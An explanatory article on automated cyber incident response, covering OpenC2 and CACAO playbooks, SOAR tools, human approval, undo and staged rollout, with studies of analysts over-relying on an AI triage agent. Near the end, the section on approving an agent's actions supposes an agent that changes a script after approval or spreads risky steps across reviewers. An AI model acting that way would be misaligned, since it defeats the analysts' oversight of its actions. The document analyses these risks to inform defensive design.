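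OpenC2 also does not address the hardest question, which is whether an action is justified. Its designers assume that somebody has already detected the event and decided, with good reason, to act. A well-formed command to deny all traffic from the company's own name server is valid OpenC2. If the sender does not include an end time or duration, the block lasts indefinitely.

### CACAO's eight kinds of step

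OpenC2 expresses single commands. OASIS has a second standard for whole playbooks, Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO). *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (November 2023) describes a playbook as a structured text file that both people and software can read. Each step has an identifier and specifies the next step.

There are eight kinds of step, and nobody may add more:

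- **Start** and **end** mark where a playbook or a branch begins and finishes.
- **Action** holds the commands to carry out.
- **Playbook action** runs another playbook.
- **Parallel** runs several branches at once and waits for all of them.
- **If**, **while** and **switch** choose a branch, repeat one, or select among several.

An author can give each action step a time limit, one successor for success and another for failure. The standard's predefined timeout variable is set to one minute. If a step exceeds its limit, the software goes to the failure step, or to the exception handler for the whole playbook if the author didn't name a failure step. In the example above, "ask an analyst" would be the failure step for all six steps. OASIS leaves the definition of success to each product, so the standard doesn't protect against the empty list in step 4.

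People can carry out CACAO steps too, so the format is usable where full automation would be reckless. One of the standard's sample commands reads "Disconnect the machine from the network and call the SOC on-call person". Lekidis, Mavroeidis and Fysarakis (2024), in *Towards Incident Response Orchestration and Automation for the Advanced Metering Infrastructure*, wrote CACAO playbooks for networks of electricity meters and tried them on a test installation against false meter readings and floods of traffic. Their response plan contains an attack by moving infected devices to a separate part of the network and changing firewall rules, and recovery can involve reinstalling the meters' firmware. They also wanted playbooks to cover the reports that EU law requires, including an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a deadline that responders could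 easily forget in an emergency.

### What reviewers can do with a fixed playbook

An administrator can give the phishing playbook's account permission to make only four kinds of change. If an attacker takes over that account, or the playbook has a bug, the account still can't be used to create an administrator or erase a server. If all the organization's playbooks share one account for convenience, that account needs every permission any of them uses, and this protection is lost. OpenC2 devices can enforce similar limits themselves. They send one standard reply to a command they don't support and another to a command they recognize but don't authorize.

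Testers can also try every route. The phishing playbook has nine, of which three end with a closed ticket and six with an analyst. Each failure adds only one route because it ends the automated part. If the playbook carried on after failures, the routes would multiply. Ten yes-or-no branches that each rejoin the main path produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes, and a loop has no fixed number of routes unless the author limits its repetitions. A playbook that hands over to a person at the first failure is therefore much easier to test than one that tries to recover by itself.

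Tests on a real network would delete real email, so playbooks need a separate test environment. *PHOENI2X* (Fysarakis, Lekidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated environment planned by the EU-funded project of the same name, which is for operators of essential services. Staff could run playbooks there to find gaps and practice the procedures. Such tests can show that step 6 follows step 5, but they are less likely to reveal that the finance department's nightly transfer depends on the account whose password step 5 resets.

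Auditors can compare what the software did with what the playbook permits. In CACAO, an identifier and the time of the last modification together specify a version. Only the original creator may issue new versions under the same identifier, and the creator can sign a playbook digitally so that recipients can detect tampering. When one playbook calls another, the author may specify which version of the second playbook to run. Otherwise, the latest available version is valid. An organization could review and sign the phishing playbook in January, then find in March that step 5 behaves differently because a colleague edited the password-reset playbook it calls. Specifying the version prevents this, but it also keeps out later corrections.

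### The "run script" step

CACAO has a fixed list of step types, but new command types can be added to the 12 it defines. One of the 12 carries OpenC2 commands, and OASIS has a separate specification for combining the two standards. Four others (Bash, PowerShell, SSH and Jupyter) can carry code in general-purpose languages. Most commercial SOAR products have a similar action for running code, often called "run script", because no vendor can anticipate every task a customer needs.

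One of the standard's sample Bash commands lists recent logins, network connections and the files in the administrator's home directory. Another Bash command could erase the disk. Both are action steps of type "bash", so an administrator who permits that type permits both. The account needs enough rights for whatever the scripts do, so the scripts can do anything the account can do on that machine, rather than only the four listed changes.

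Someone can still review a fixed script, but CACAO makes this harder by requiring complex scripts to be stored in Base64, an encoding that turns readable code into a long string of letters and digits. A reviewer who reads only the playbook file will see that there is a script but not what it does. A command can be labeled with the activity it performs, such as "disconnect-system", which helps people search for playbooks but doesn't restrict the command.

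Even a carefully reviewed script can run an attacker's code, because its commands may contain variables that the software fills in during the incident. Suppose a script inserts the name of an email attachment into a command line without checking it. The attacker chooses that name and can include a semicolon followed by a second command. The machine will run that command too, even though the script's text hasn't changed since it was reviewed.

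OpenC2 has a similar loophole, even though its verbs are fixed. One of its targets is a process (a running program), which can have a free-text field for the full command line used to start it. A device that accepts "start" with this target and uses that field could run almost anything its permissions allow. The danger depends on the device's profile and permissions, and can't be judged by counting verbs.

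It is better to turn each useful script into its own action. A script that only resets passwords and rejects any input other than an account name is as easy to permit and test as a vendor-supplied action. This takes more work for each script, which is presumably why the generic step is so popular.

### EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated

The US government has run automatic blocking across many agencies with far fewer actions than OpenC2 has. Under EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, internet providers filtered traffic to and from civilian federal agencies, using indicators from the Department of Homeland Security. The department's privacy impact assessment of April 2013 describes two countermeasures, DNS sinkholing and email filtering. With DNS sinkholing, when an agency computer looked up a malicious domain, the provider answered with the address of a safe server, so malware on the computer couldn't reach its operator.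 Email filtering caught messages that matched an indicator before they reached agency staff.

The system had only two countermeasures, so before most agencies had joined, the department could publish a document explaining what each one did and what personal information it might collect. That would have been very hard for a system with a "run script" step. Both countermeasures were also fairly mild, since a wrong indicator could make a website unreachable or hold back an email but couldn't shut down an agency's servers.

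The short list of actions also left a large gap in protection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in January 2016 that the system could block malicious email but not malicious content in web traffic. The department planned to add web blocking that year. Only 5 of the 23 agencies the auditors examined were receiving the system's intrusion prevention services at the time. Attackers can use channels that the approved actions don't cover, so leaving actions off the list for safety means missing some attacks.

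### Analysts and SOAR tools

There is little experimental evidence about how playbook software affects its users. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), Bridges, Rice and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran what they call the first hands-on user study. They built a test network with simulated users and attacks and a full set of SOC software. Twenty-four participants then used six commercial SOAR tools to investigate staged incidents.

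The tools made investigations more efficient and reduced switching between programs. But the participants' tickets became less accurate and less complete, which is worrying because the next analyst will rely on them. Perhaps people check less when software has already filled in most of the answer, although the study wasn't designed to isolate the cause. Senior analysts were concerned about too much automation, and participants preferred tools that helped them decide. But their preferences correlated slightly negatively with performance, so they were a poor guide for buyers. Twenty-four people are too few to rank six products, and the researchers found that much depended on how each tool was configured.

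Government advice is similarly cautious. In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and agencies in several other countries published guidance on SOAR and on security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect logs and raise the alerts that start playbooks. The agencies warn that a SOAR system must act only on real security events and must not interfere with normal network activity or human responders. They don't see it as a replacement for those responders, and they advise organizations to get accurate alerts from a SIEM before adding automated response. This order makes sense because if most alerts are false, even a flawless playbook will mostly do damage.

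The agencies also stress that both kinds of system continuously need skilled staff. Buyers can easily underestimate the cost of that staff when a vendor demonstrates a finished playbook.

### Keeping playbooks up to date

A playbook can go wrong without anyone editing it, because the products it controls change. Suppose 30 of an organization's playbooks use the same mail filter, and each playbook has nine routes. When the vendor changes the filter's interface, staff must retest 270 routes. New attacks, new products and departmental reorganizations add to the work.

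Kremer and colleagues note that analysts, who may face thousands of alerts a day, need expertise in both incidents and every connected tool to write and maintain playbooks. Sharing playbooks is of limited help. OASIS expects that organizations will rarely use a shared playbook without changes, because networks and products differ. Proprietary formats add to the work. Lekidis and colleagues point out that an organization that switches SOAR vendors has to convert and retune all its playbooks, and many stay with the old vendor instead.

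CACAO addresses the format of shared playbooks but not the other obstacles to using them. Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge*, list outdated information, unclear versions and inconsistent design among these obstacles. They built a free system for storing and managing playbooks, and they cite a study of 1,217 playbooks that found ambiguity in how organizations define and adapt them. Zych, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2023), in *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks*, estimate that even a simple CACAO playbook runs to hundreds of lines of code. The advantage of a fixed playbook is that people can review it, but few will review that many lines well. Zych and colleagues propose drawing playbooks as flowcharts in a notation that businesses already use, though many constructs can be drawn in several ways, which complicates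 automatic conversion.

Kremer and colleagues' IC-SECURE helps analysts write playbooks by suggesting one step at a time. The analyst selects a module in an unfinished playbook, and a neural network scores every available module, such as a firewall or a tool for removing malware, as a possible next step. The scores depend on the alert, the selected module and the playbook so far. The analyst then picks one of the top few suggestions or a special suggestion to end the branch.

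They tested it on three sets of alerts and playbooks, hiding parts of finished playbooks and checking whether the model could restore them:

| Alert rules | Playbooks | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 23 | 26 |
| 60 | 12 | 21 |
| 55 | 18 | 40 |

In the paper's detailed results, the first suggestion was correct about 60 to 80 percent of the time, although the abstract gives a figure above 80 percent. The top five suggestions included more than 95 percent of the correct modules, so a list of five could save an analyst a lot of searching.

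The test was easier than the real task of writing a playbook for an attack nobody has seen. The researchers divided the data by alert, but several alerts shared each playbook (five on average in the second set), so a model tested on one alert had often trained on the same playbook through another. They also put all alerts that led to rare modules into the training data. The model's input lists an alert's fields but not their values, so it can't distinguish an alert about an attacker's address from one about the company's name server. The test also measured whether suggestions matched the original playbook, not whether they were safe, so a wrong suggestion to look something up counted the same as a wrong suggestion to delete files.

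These errors are tolerable because IC-SECURE works before the playbook runs. An analyst chooses each step, and the organization can test every path through the finished playbook. With the same error rate, the model would be far more dangerous if it chose steps during an incident and its first choice went straight to the firewall.

### The list and the order

The phishing playbook limits software to four kinds of change, where the number of possible responses would otherwise be unlimited. If the software could make these changes in any order, using each at most once, there would be 64 possible sequences of one to four changes. The playbook fixes the order, which leaves only four sequences: step 2 alone; steps 2 and 3; steps 2, 3 and 5; or all four changes.

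The conditions for taking an action matter at least as much as the list of permitted actions. An agent restricted to the same four changes could still reset every administrator's password during an outage, or block the payroll provider because an email mentioned it. Step 4 of the playbook prevents the first mistake by sending administrators' accounts to an analyst, and step 1 makes the second less likely by requiring evidence about the domain.

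The list of action types therefore matters less for review than its prominence suggests. Reviewers need to know what will run and when, and a short list is one way to make that manageable. A playbook that used 200 action types in a fixed sequence would be tedious to review, but still possible. So would a playbook made entirely of fixed scripts, with no variables an attacker could influence, even though "run script" is as open-ended as an action can be. The list is essential for permissions, which apply to types of action and remain in force even when actions run in the wrong order.

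Designers can build some of the order into the actions themselves, much as the "block" command has its log search built in. For example, the tool that ends sessions could be set to run only if a password reset has just succeeded. But someone has to work out how the actions affect one another. Four actions make 12 ordered pairs, and OpenC2's twenty make 380. If an agent can write its own commands, the set of actions isn't fixed, so nobody can list all the pairs in advance.

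## Human approval and undoing automated actions

The phishing playbook involves an analyst only when a step fails or the evidence is unclear. Many organizations require a person to approve every automated change, at least for the first few months. Approval can stop a wrongful block before it does any harm, but only if the person notices the mistake, and it also delays justified blocks. Organizations can instead let the software act and reverse any mistakes afterwards, but this works only for reversible actions.

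### Before each action, in advance, or afterwards

With case-by-case approval, level 5 on the ten-step scale, the software proposes one action against one target, such as isolating a particular laptop, and waits for a person to approve or reject it. With advance approval, usually level 7, a person authorizes a class of actions once, and the software then takes them without further approval. People can still review those actions afterwards and undo the wrong ones.

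Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of its incident response service choose when it may contain a resource without asking them first. AWS's *Contain* describes a default setting, "Approval Required", under which AWS contains nothing without explicit permission for that case. "Contain Confirmed" gives permission in advance for any resource that AWS has confirmed to be compromised, and "Contain Suspected" extends this to resources that AWS's engineers consider very likely to be compromised. An account's setting overrides the organization's, so a company could approve containment in advance for its test systems but require its own staff to approve any containment of its online shop.

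Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, has let customers choose whether to require approval based on a file's location. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes one setting that requires approval only for actions on files in core folders, such as the Windows folder, and a stricter one that requires it for files anywhere outside temporary folders. This resembles the low-regret method because quarantining a system file by mistake can stop a computer from working, while most temporary files are easy to replace.

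### What the approver sees

Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* describes an approval step with four parts: a formatted message, a yes-or-no prompt, a branch that depends on the answer, and the action. Splunk recommends such prompts especially for new installations. They can be permanent, or temporary while the team builds confidence in the playbook.

The approver may know little beyond what the message contains. An analyst can answer "Isolate LAPTOP-0417?" in seconds, but the question provides almost no basis for a decision. A more useful prompt would include the laptop's user, the evidence against the laptop, the work that isolation would interrupt, and how to reverse it. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* describes a fuller design, in which the analyst approves or rejects a proposal and can first open the investigation behind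 it or search the underlying data, though a busy analyst may do neither.

### When nobody answers

Vendors differ on what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In Defender for Endpoint, a pending request expired after seven days, and Microsoft treated that as a rejection. *MDR threat response*, from the security company Sophos, explains that in "Collaborate" mode the staff who monitor a customer's network need written authorization before they act. However, the customer can tick a box that lets them go ahead if they have phoned every listed contact and nobody has responded. This option is close to level 6, at which the person has a limited time to veto.

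An unanswered request isn't evidence about whether the attack is real, so the break-even rule still applies. If the evidence against the file server in the earlier example puts the probability of an attack at 50 percent, and isolating the server is worthwhile above 20 percent, letting the request expire is a mistake. But when nobody is around, an attack can do more damage because no analyst will deal with it in half an hour, and a wrongful isolation does more harm because nobody will reverse it until Monday. A company that doesn't use its file server on weekends should probably let software isolate it on a Saturday night, but a hospital probably shouldn't.

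### The financial-sector pilot

A trial in the financial sector measured how long approval can take. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes a project that APL ran from October 2017 to September 2018 with three financial institutions and FS-ISAC, the industry's organization for sharing threat information. None of the three institutions had used security automation before.

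Software at FS-ISAC gave each incoming indicator a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The indicator is on an allowlist |
| 1 | Undetermined (the default) |
| 2 | One source corroborates it |
| 3 | Several sources corroborate it |

The designers required that the default score do no harm and that different scores lead to different actions. In an institution's typical workflow, SOAR software looked up the indicator's reputation, searched 30 days of logs for machines that had contacted it, and put the results in a ticket. An analyst read the ticket and chose a response, which the software carried out.

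| Stage | Pilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 1 minute | 5 hours 49 minutes |
| Begin the response | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| Carry out the response and close the ticket | 3 hours 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 7 minutes | 9 hours 59 minutes |

The pilot was about three times as fast overall as the manual process, but its last stage took far longer. Nearly all of that stage was spent waiting in a queue for an analyst. The manual process probably had its own queue earlier, within the four hours before anyone began to respond. Without the wait, the pilot's whole process would have taken about 7 minutes. The totals are approximate because Frick adds median scoring times to averages.

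Frick's results do not include how many proposed blocks the analysts rejected, so readers cannot tell whether the three-hour delay was worthwhile. It only helped attackers if the analysts approved every block, but it may have been well worth it if they rejected one in ten. Frick advises organizations to make the human step easy to remove as they grow more comfortable with the automation. He also says human involvement is one of the first bottlenecks to appear as the workload grows.

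The example detector in the first section proposes 1,020 blocks a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 34 hours, which is more than four analysts could complete in eight-hour shifts.

### Microsoft's change of default

In May 2020, Defender for Endpoint still required approval for every repair by default. *Automate the boring for your SOC with automatic investigation and remediation!* (Riggs, 2020) ranked the product's settings from "Basic", the default, to "Best", full automation. Microsoft then made full automation the default for organizations that joined on or after August 16, 2020. In January 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on the company's blog, announced that existing customers who had opted into preview features would switch to full automation on February 16. Customers could change the setting back, and device groups for which they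 had already chosen a level would keep it.

The post attributes the change to more accurate malware detection, a new undo function and better infrastructure for investigations, but it gives no accuracy figures. Its main evidence is that organizations with full automation had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with less automation.

That comparison is weak evidence for the setting's benefits. Customers chose their level, and those that chose full automation may have had more devices, more malware or better security teams. The lower levels also seem to include "No automated response", at which this feature removes nothing. Even with identical customers, some gap would be almost certain, because requests that nobody answered expired as rejections. The figure also doesn't separate wrongful removals from correct ones. "High-confidence" is the software's own rating,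 so removing a harmless program wrongly rated as high-confidence malware would raise the total.

Microsoft had the data for a better test, which was to compare organizations that joined in the weeks before August 16 with those that joined in the weeks after. The two groups were probably similar except for the default, so the comparison would have removed most of the bias. Counting how often each group undid a repair would have given a rough measure of wrongful repairs. In 2024, Microsoft's documentation still cited the 40 percent figure and attributed it to data from "the past year".

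Automatic repair has since become harder to distinguish from ordinary antivirus protection, which was Watson and Hancock's example of automation that companies accept without much thought. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that automated investigation would stop running as a separate feature of Defender for Endpoint, and it completed the change in early September. Detection and response now run as part of the always-on antivirus software. Customers can no longer start an automated investigation by hand, and playbooks that did so stopped working. Microsoft suggests running a full antivirus scan instead. It does not mention the approval settings in the announcement, but it warns that investigations will no longer appear as a distinct type, which may affect monitoring and reporting.

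### Do approvers catch mistakes?

Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article about AI investigators in SOCs, that analysts whose AI had labeled attacks "safe" missed three times as many of them as analysts without AI advice. The figure almost certainly comes from a Microsoft trial that Bono (2025) published a year earlier in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

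Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it classified as malicious first. A third group of 59 saw the emails in that same order but without the verdicts. The analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified correctly and one for each harmless email, and those who were both fast and accurate received more money.

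The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some. He marked some malicious emails "not malicious" and gave each an explanation that would suit a harmless email of the same kind. He did the reverse for some harmless ones. Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted mistake of each type. The group that saw verdicts also learned that the agent was right in 80 percent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts.

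| Agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | With the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Recognized the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Recognized a harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The rise from 17 to 46 percent is a factor of 2.7, which is presumably the source of "three times". Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages correspond to roughly 9 misses among 52 analysts and 26 among 56. Part of the difference may also come from the order of the emails. For analysts who saw verdicts, the planted attack was never among the first five emails, when the analysts were freshest. The third group's results could have shown how much the order mattered,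 but Bono's table of errors omits them.

Relying on the agent was reasonable in this trial. Of the 20 emails an analyst saw marked "not malicious", 19 were harmless. At the table's rates, the verdicts prevented about 4 false alarms among those 19 and caused about 0.3 extra missed attacks, or one for every 14 false alarms avoided. That is worthwhile if a missed attack does less harm than 14 false alarms, but not for an organization that could lose everything to one stolen password.

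The second row is more relevant to approving automated actions, because a request to contain something normally starts from a verdict of "malicious". Analysts agreed with 54 percent of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. Suppose software proposes an action for each of the five emails marked malicious, four of which are real attacks. After review, about 3.5 justified actions and 0.5 wrongful ones would remain. Approval would raise the share of correct actions from 80 to about 87 percent, but would also stop 12 percent of the justified ones. Bono concludes that the analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since they spent more time on malicious emails and did no worse than the control group on emails the agent had wrongly marked malicious. However, the trial was too small to exclude a substantial effect, and even the control group misjudged almost half of those wrongly marked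 emails.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a much better result for human review, but it comes from a mathematical model, in which reviewing every alert cuts the probability that a harmless event leads to action from 14.3 to 0.7 percent but also lowers detection of real attacks from 98.4 to 88.5 percent. These figures imply that reviewers confirm 90 percent of real attacks, close to Bono's 88 percent, but only 5 percent of false alarms, compared with his 54 percent. Bono's planted emails may have been unusually hard to judge, but anyone who uses such a model to justify an approval step should first measure how many wrongful proposals their own reviewers catch.

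The share of wrongful proposals that reviewers notice also affects when a team can safely remove a temporary prompt. By the rule of three, a run of 3,000 approvals without a rejection limits the error rate to 0.1 percent only if reviewers notice every wrongful proposal. If they notice only 46 percent, the limit rises to about 0.22 percent, and the team needs about 6,500 approvals without a rejection to bring it back to 0.1 percent. Checking a random sample of approved actions more thoroughly would be quicker.

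### Alerts that nobody reviews

The product that Bono tested closes the emails it considers harmless, so analysts never see them. He calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and supports it because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Analysts working under this protocol found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many when it was less accurate and malicious emails were more common. About 83 percent of the gain came from the shorter queue.

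Reviewers contribute more than the argument implies. Even after the agent had labeled an attack harmless, 54 percent of the analysts caught it, whereas automatic closing would have missed it. Even so, the extra review may well not be worth the time, because analysts had to read 20 emails to find that one attack. Microsoft has since begun to extend the agent to some alerts about accounts and cloud systems, where a missed attack could do more damage than a missed phishing email.

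Security staff seem more worried about AI verdicts that confirm an attack than about those that dismiss one. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports that 536 professionals surveyed by the training organization SANS were comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real. In Bono's trial, however, the measurable harm came from verdicts that dismissed an attack. The concerns of practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were closer to that result. They ranked overreliance above the tendency of language models to make things up, and worried that a model they trusted would let an attack through.

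A compromise is to limit which alerts the software may close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found in simulations that language models removed 90 percent of the false alarms they were given but also closed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Its recommended design applies a fixed policy first and sends alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts without consulting the model. As a result, 80 percent of the detected attacks reached an analyst however the model would have classified them.

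### Making review more independent

Reviewers help most when they make different mistakes from the software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code, summarizes research finding that people over-rely on an AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. The research also found that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Bono's false explanations were plausible by design, so reading them would not have helped much, though opening the email might have.

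An approval prompt could show analysts the evidence and reveal the proposed action only after they have chosen their own. This takes longer, so it suits occasional serious actions better than hundreds of small ones.

Experience at a university's SOC supports making an AI assistant's answers easy to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months there, during which the researchers built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. They later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so analysts could see the evidence in the form they would have collected themselves. Analysts reused its output in more than 90 percent of cases, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time, based on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. Overreliance would also produce high reuse, and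 only checking the closed cases for missed attacks could distinguish it from justified trust.

### What undo can restore

An automated action is easiest to undo when it changes one setting and the software has saved the old value. For example, AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* for isolating a rented server first saves the server's firewall settings to a storage area. It then replaces them with settings that allow all traffic, and finally with settings that isolate the server. The server keeps running, and the operator can have the procedure copy its disk as evidence. To release the server, the procedure restores the saved settings. AWS has a similar procedure for user accounts.

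AWS warns that the restoration may fail and leave the server in an inconsistent state, so staff should be prepared to finish it by hand. Isolation could also stop between its two changes of settings, which would leave the suspect server more exposed than before. Loading the saved copy may erase any legitimate changes an administrator made to the firewall while the server was isolated.

Restoring a setting doesn't restore what happened while it was changed:

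| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Remove the block | Orders or messages that never arrived |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Interrupted transfers and missed backups |
| Disable an account | Enable it | Scheduled jobs that failed |
| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Work that stopped without it |
| Reset a password | Issue another one | Programs that still use the old password |
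| Kill a running program | None; someone can only start it again | Unsaved work, and evidence that was in memory |
| Erase and reinstall a machine | Restore a backup, if there is one | Everything since the backup, including traces of the attacker |

Microsoft also lists only some automated repairs as reversible. For automated investigations in Defender for Business, its product for smaller companies, it names six repairs: quarantining a file, removing an entry from the Windows registry, killing a process, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a scheduled task. All except killing a process are also on its list of actions that customers can undo.

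Undoing an automated action can require more permission than taking it. According to a reply in *Defender XDR*, a discussion on Microsoft's forum, a local administrator can have permission to quarantine files but not to restore them, which requires the role of Security Administrator or higher. The reply suggests that local staff request a restoration by ticket. This restriction makes it harder for an attacker with a stolen local account to release malware, but a wrongful quarantine lasts until someone at headquarters acts on the ticket. Devices and accounts contained by attack disruption are easier to find because the incident page has buttons to release a device or enable an account, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

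### How long a mistake lasts

The cost of a wrongful action that someone later reverses is roughly

*C* = *R* + *h* × (time to notice + time to reverse)

where *h* is the harm per hour while the action is in force and *R* is the harm that remains afterwards. Undo shortens the last term and does nothing about *R*. Suppose the $20,000 cost of wrongly isolating the file server consists of $5,000 an hour for four hours. If the staff can notice the mistake and reverse it within one hour, *C* falls to $5,000, and the break-even probability falls from 20 to about 6 percent. This supports Microsoft's reasoning that an undo function justifies more automation, provided somebody notices the mistakes.

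How quickly people notice a mistaken automated action depends on who is affected, and nobody seems to have published measurements. If software isolates a busy file server, users will probably call within minutes. If it quarantines a program that runs once a month, the first sign of trouble may come weeks later, when few people would connect it with a security alert. An analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert with a click, but the mistake is even harder to notice because no user will complain that the security team overlooked an intruder.

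The deadline for undoing an automated action can pass before anyone needs to undo it. In 2020, when Microsoft introduced a way to undo many repairs at once, Riggs noted that customers had to use it within seven days. If a monthly job needs a quarantined file, the job will probably next run, and fail, after those seven days have passed.

Automatic expiry works better for blocks because it reverses mistakes that nobody has noticed. A seven-day block on an address that only a monthly job uses will probably end before the job runs. But expiry would be dangerous for an isolated machine because the malware would still be there when the machine reconnected.

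### Approving and undoing an agent's actions

An analyst who approves actions case by case can consider any proposal they understand, even if its action type is new and not on any list. "Isolate this laptop" is easy to understand, but a 40-line script that a language-model agent has just written is much harder, and the analyst may have to rely on a summary from the same agent. If the analyst misreads the script, it still runs with their approval. If the agent can change the script after approval, or the script downloads more code when it runs, the code that runs may differ from what the analyst reviewed.

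A reviewer also needs to know how a proposal fits with the steps before and after it. An agent might ask to turn off a backup job, then to isolate the backup server, and an hour later to erase an infected machine. Each request could look sensible to a different analyst on a different shift. Showing reviewers the whole plan would help, but the agent may revise it after each result, and a reviewer must then decide on every revision.

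Advance approval depends far more on the types of action being known. "Contain Confirmed" is a meaningful permission because AWS publishes a list of the containment actions it supports, so a customer can find out what they do before agreeing. Giving an agent the same permission and a command line would authorize anything it classified as containment. Banstola and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their assistant a fixed set of functions that could read data but not change it. The assistant can't compose its own actions, so a bad run only wastes an investigation.

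To reverse specific changes, an operator has to know what they were. The AWS procedure saves the firewall settings because its author knew that isolation would alter them. For an arbitrary script, the operator could save a copy of the whole machine beforehand and restore it if something goes wrong. This works without a list of the script's actions, but it also discards every legitimate change made since the copy, and it covers only that machine. If the script has sent a confidential file to an outside scanning service or told a supplier's system to cancel an order, restoring the machine will not retrieve the file or reinstate the order.

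## Staged rollout of rules and automatic actions

In a staged rollout, defenders apply a new rule or automatic action to a small group of machines first and extend it to more only if nothing breaks. This limits how many machines they may have to restore from saved copies, which is manageable for one machine but a lot of work for 10,000. If the first group contains 1 percent of the machines and someone notices a fault before the rollout expands, the other 99 percent never receive the faulty change.

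### What to widen

Organizations can widen automation by number of machines, by the machines' importance, or by playbook step, and many combine these.

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers from the US agencies CISA and FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), describes the usual sequence for staging a rollout by number of users. The maker's own staff use a new version first, followed by a few customers, called the canary group, and then growing shares of the rest.

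Within that sequence, the least important systems usually come first. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company releases new software to its employees' traffic first and then to customers on its free plan. Similarly, a company could begin with test machines, continue with laptops, and leave domain controllers until last. But a rule that has worked on 9,000 laptops has not been tested on a domain controller, so the first controller needs its own stage, while the others still handle logins. This order also delays new protection for the machines attackers most want to control, which get it last.

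With playbooks, teams can automate the read-only steps first and keep approving each change by hand. Some changes should become automatic together, such as resetting a stolen password and ending the open sessions in the phishing playbook. If only the reset were automatic, the attacker would stay logged in until an analyst approved ending the sessions.

### Splunk's advice on adoption

Splunk's *Earning approval for automation activities in your organization* covers the organizational side. It is a vendor's advice, drawn from its consultants' experience with installations, and it includes no data on results. Splunk recommends five stages:

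1. Learn to use the SOAR software on its own.
2. Run automatic queries on data already in Splunk.
3. Connect the security tools that the SOC controls.
4. Connect outside services that supply information or analysis.
5. Connect the large systems that the whole organization uses.

Splunk warns that projects to automate everything at once tend to stop entirely when one part stalls. It also suggests agreeing on a playbook's purpose and limits, then building a prototype, because colleagues often can't say what they need until they have seen the software work.

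The five stages seem to be ordered more by who controls each system than by how much harm a mistake could do. At stage 3, a playbook could already block traffic at the SOC's firewall, whereas most connections at stage 4 only look up information. A cautious team would therefore also start each stage with read-only steps.

Splunk and government agencies disagree about who is ready for SOAR. Splunk argues that small, understaffed teams often need it most, and Splunk's *Stage 2 of the SOAR Adoption Maturity Model* includes basic response tasks for organizations that have only begun to write SOC procedures. ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) advises that SOAR is usually unsuitable without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

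Splunk has a product to sell, but both can be right about different steps. A small team can save time with automatic lookups and loses little when one goes wrong. Automatic isolation is riskier for a small team, which has fewer people to notice and reverse a mistake. The agencies recommend running a proof of concept, perhaps limited to one business area or major risk, and asking the analysts who used it whether it worked.

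### What a first group can reveal

Suppose a faulty update crashes each machine with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that a first group of *n* machines reveals the fault is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the fault affects 1 percent of machines, a group of 100 reveals it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A group of 500 reveals it with probability 99 percent. Rarer faults need much larger groups:

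| Share of machines affected | Group of 100 | Group of 500 | Group of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff learn of only half the failures, a fault that affects 1 percent of machines is as hard to find as one that affects 0.5 percent, and the chance of finding it in a group of 100 falls from 63 to 39 percent. Monitoring software can detect crashes, but wrongful blocks are easier to miss.

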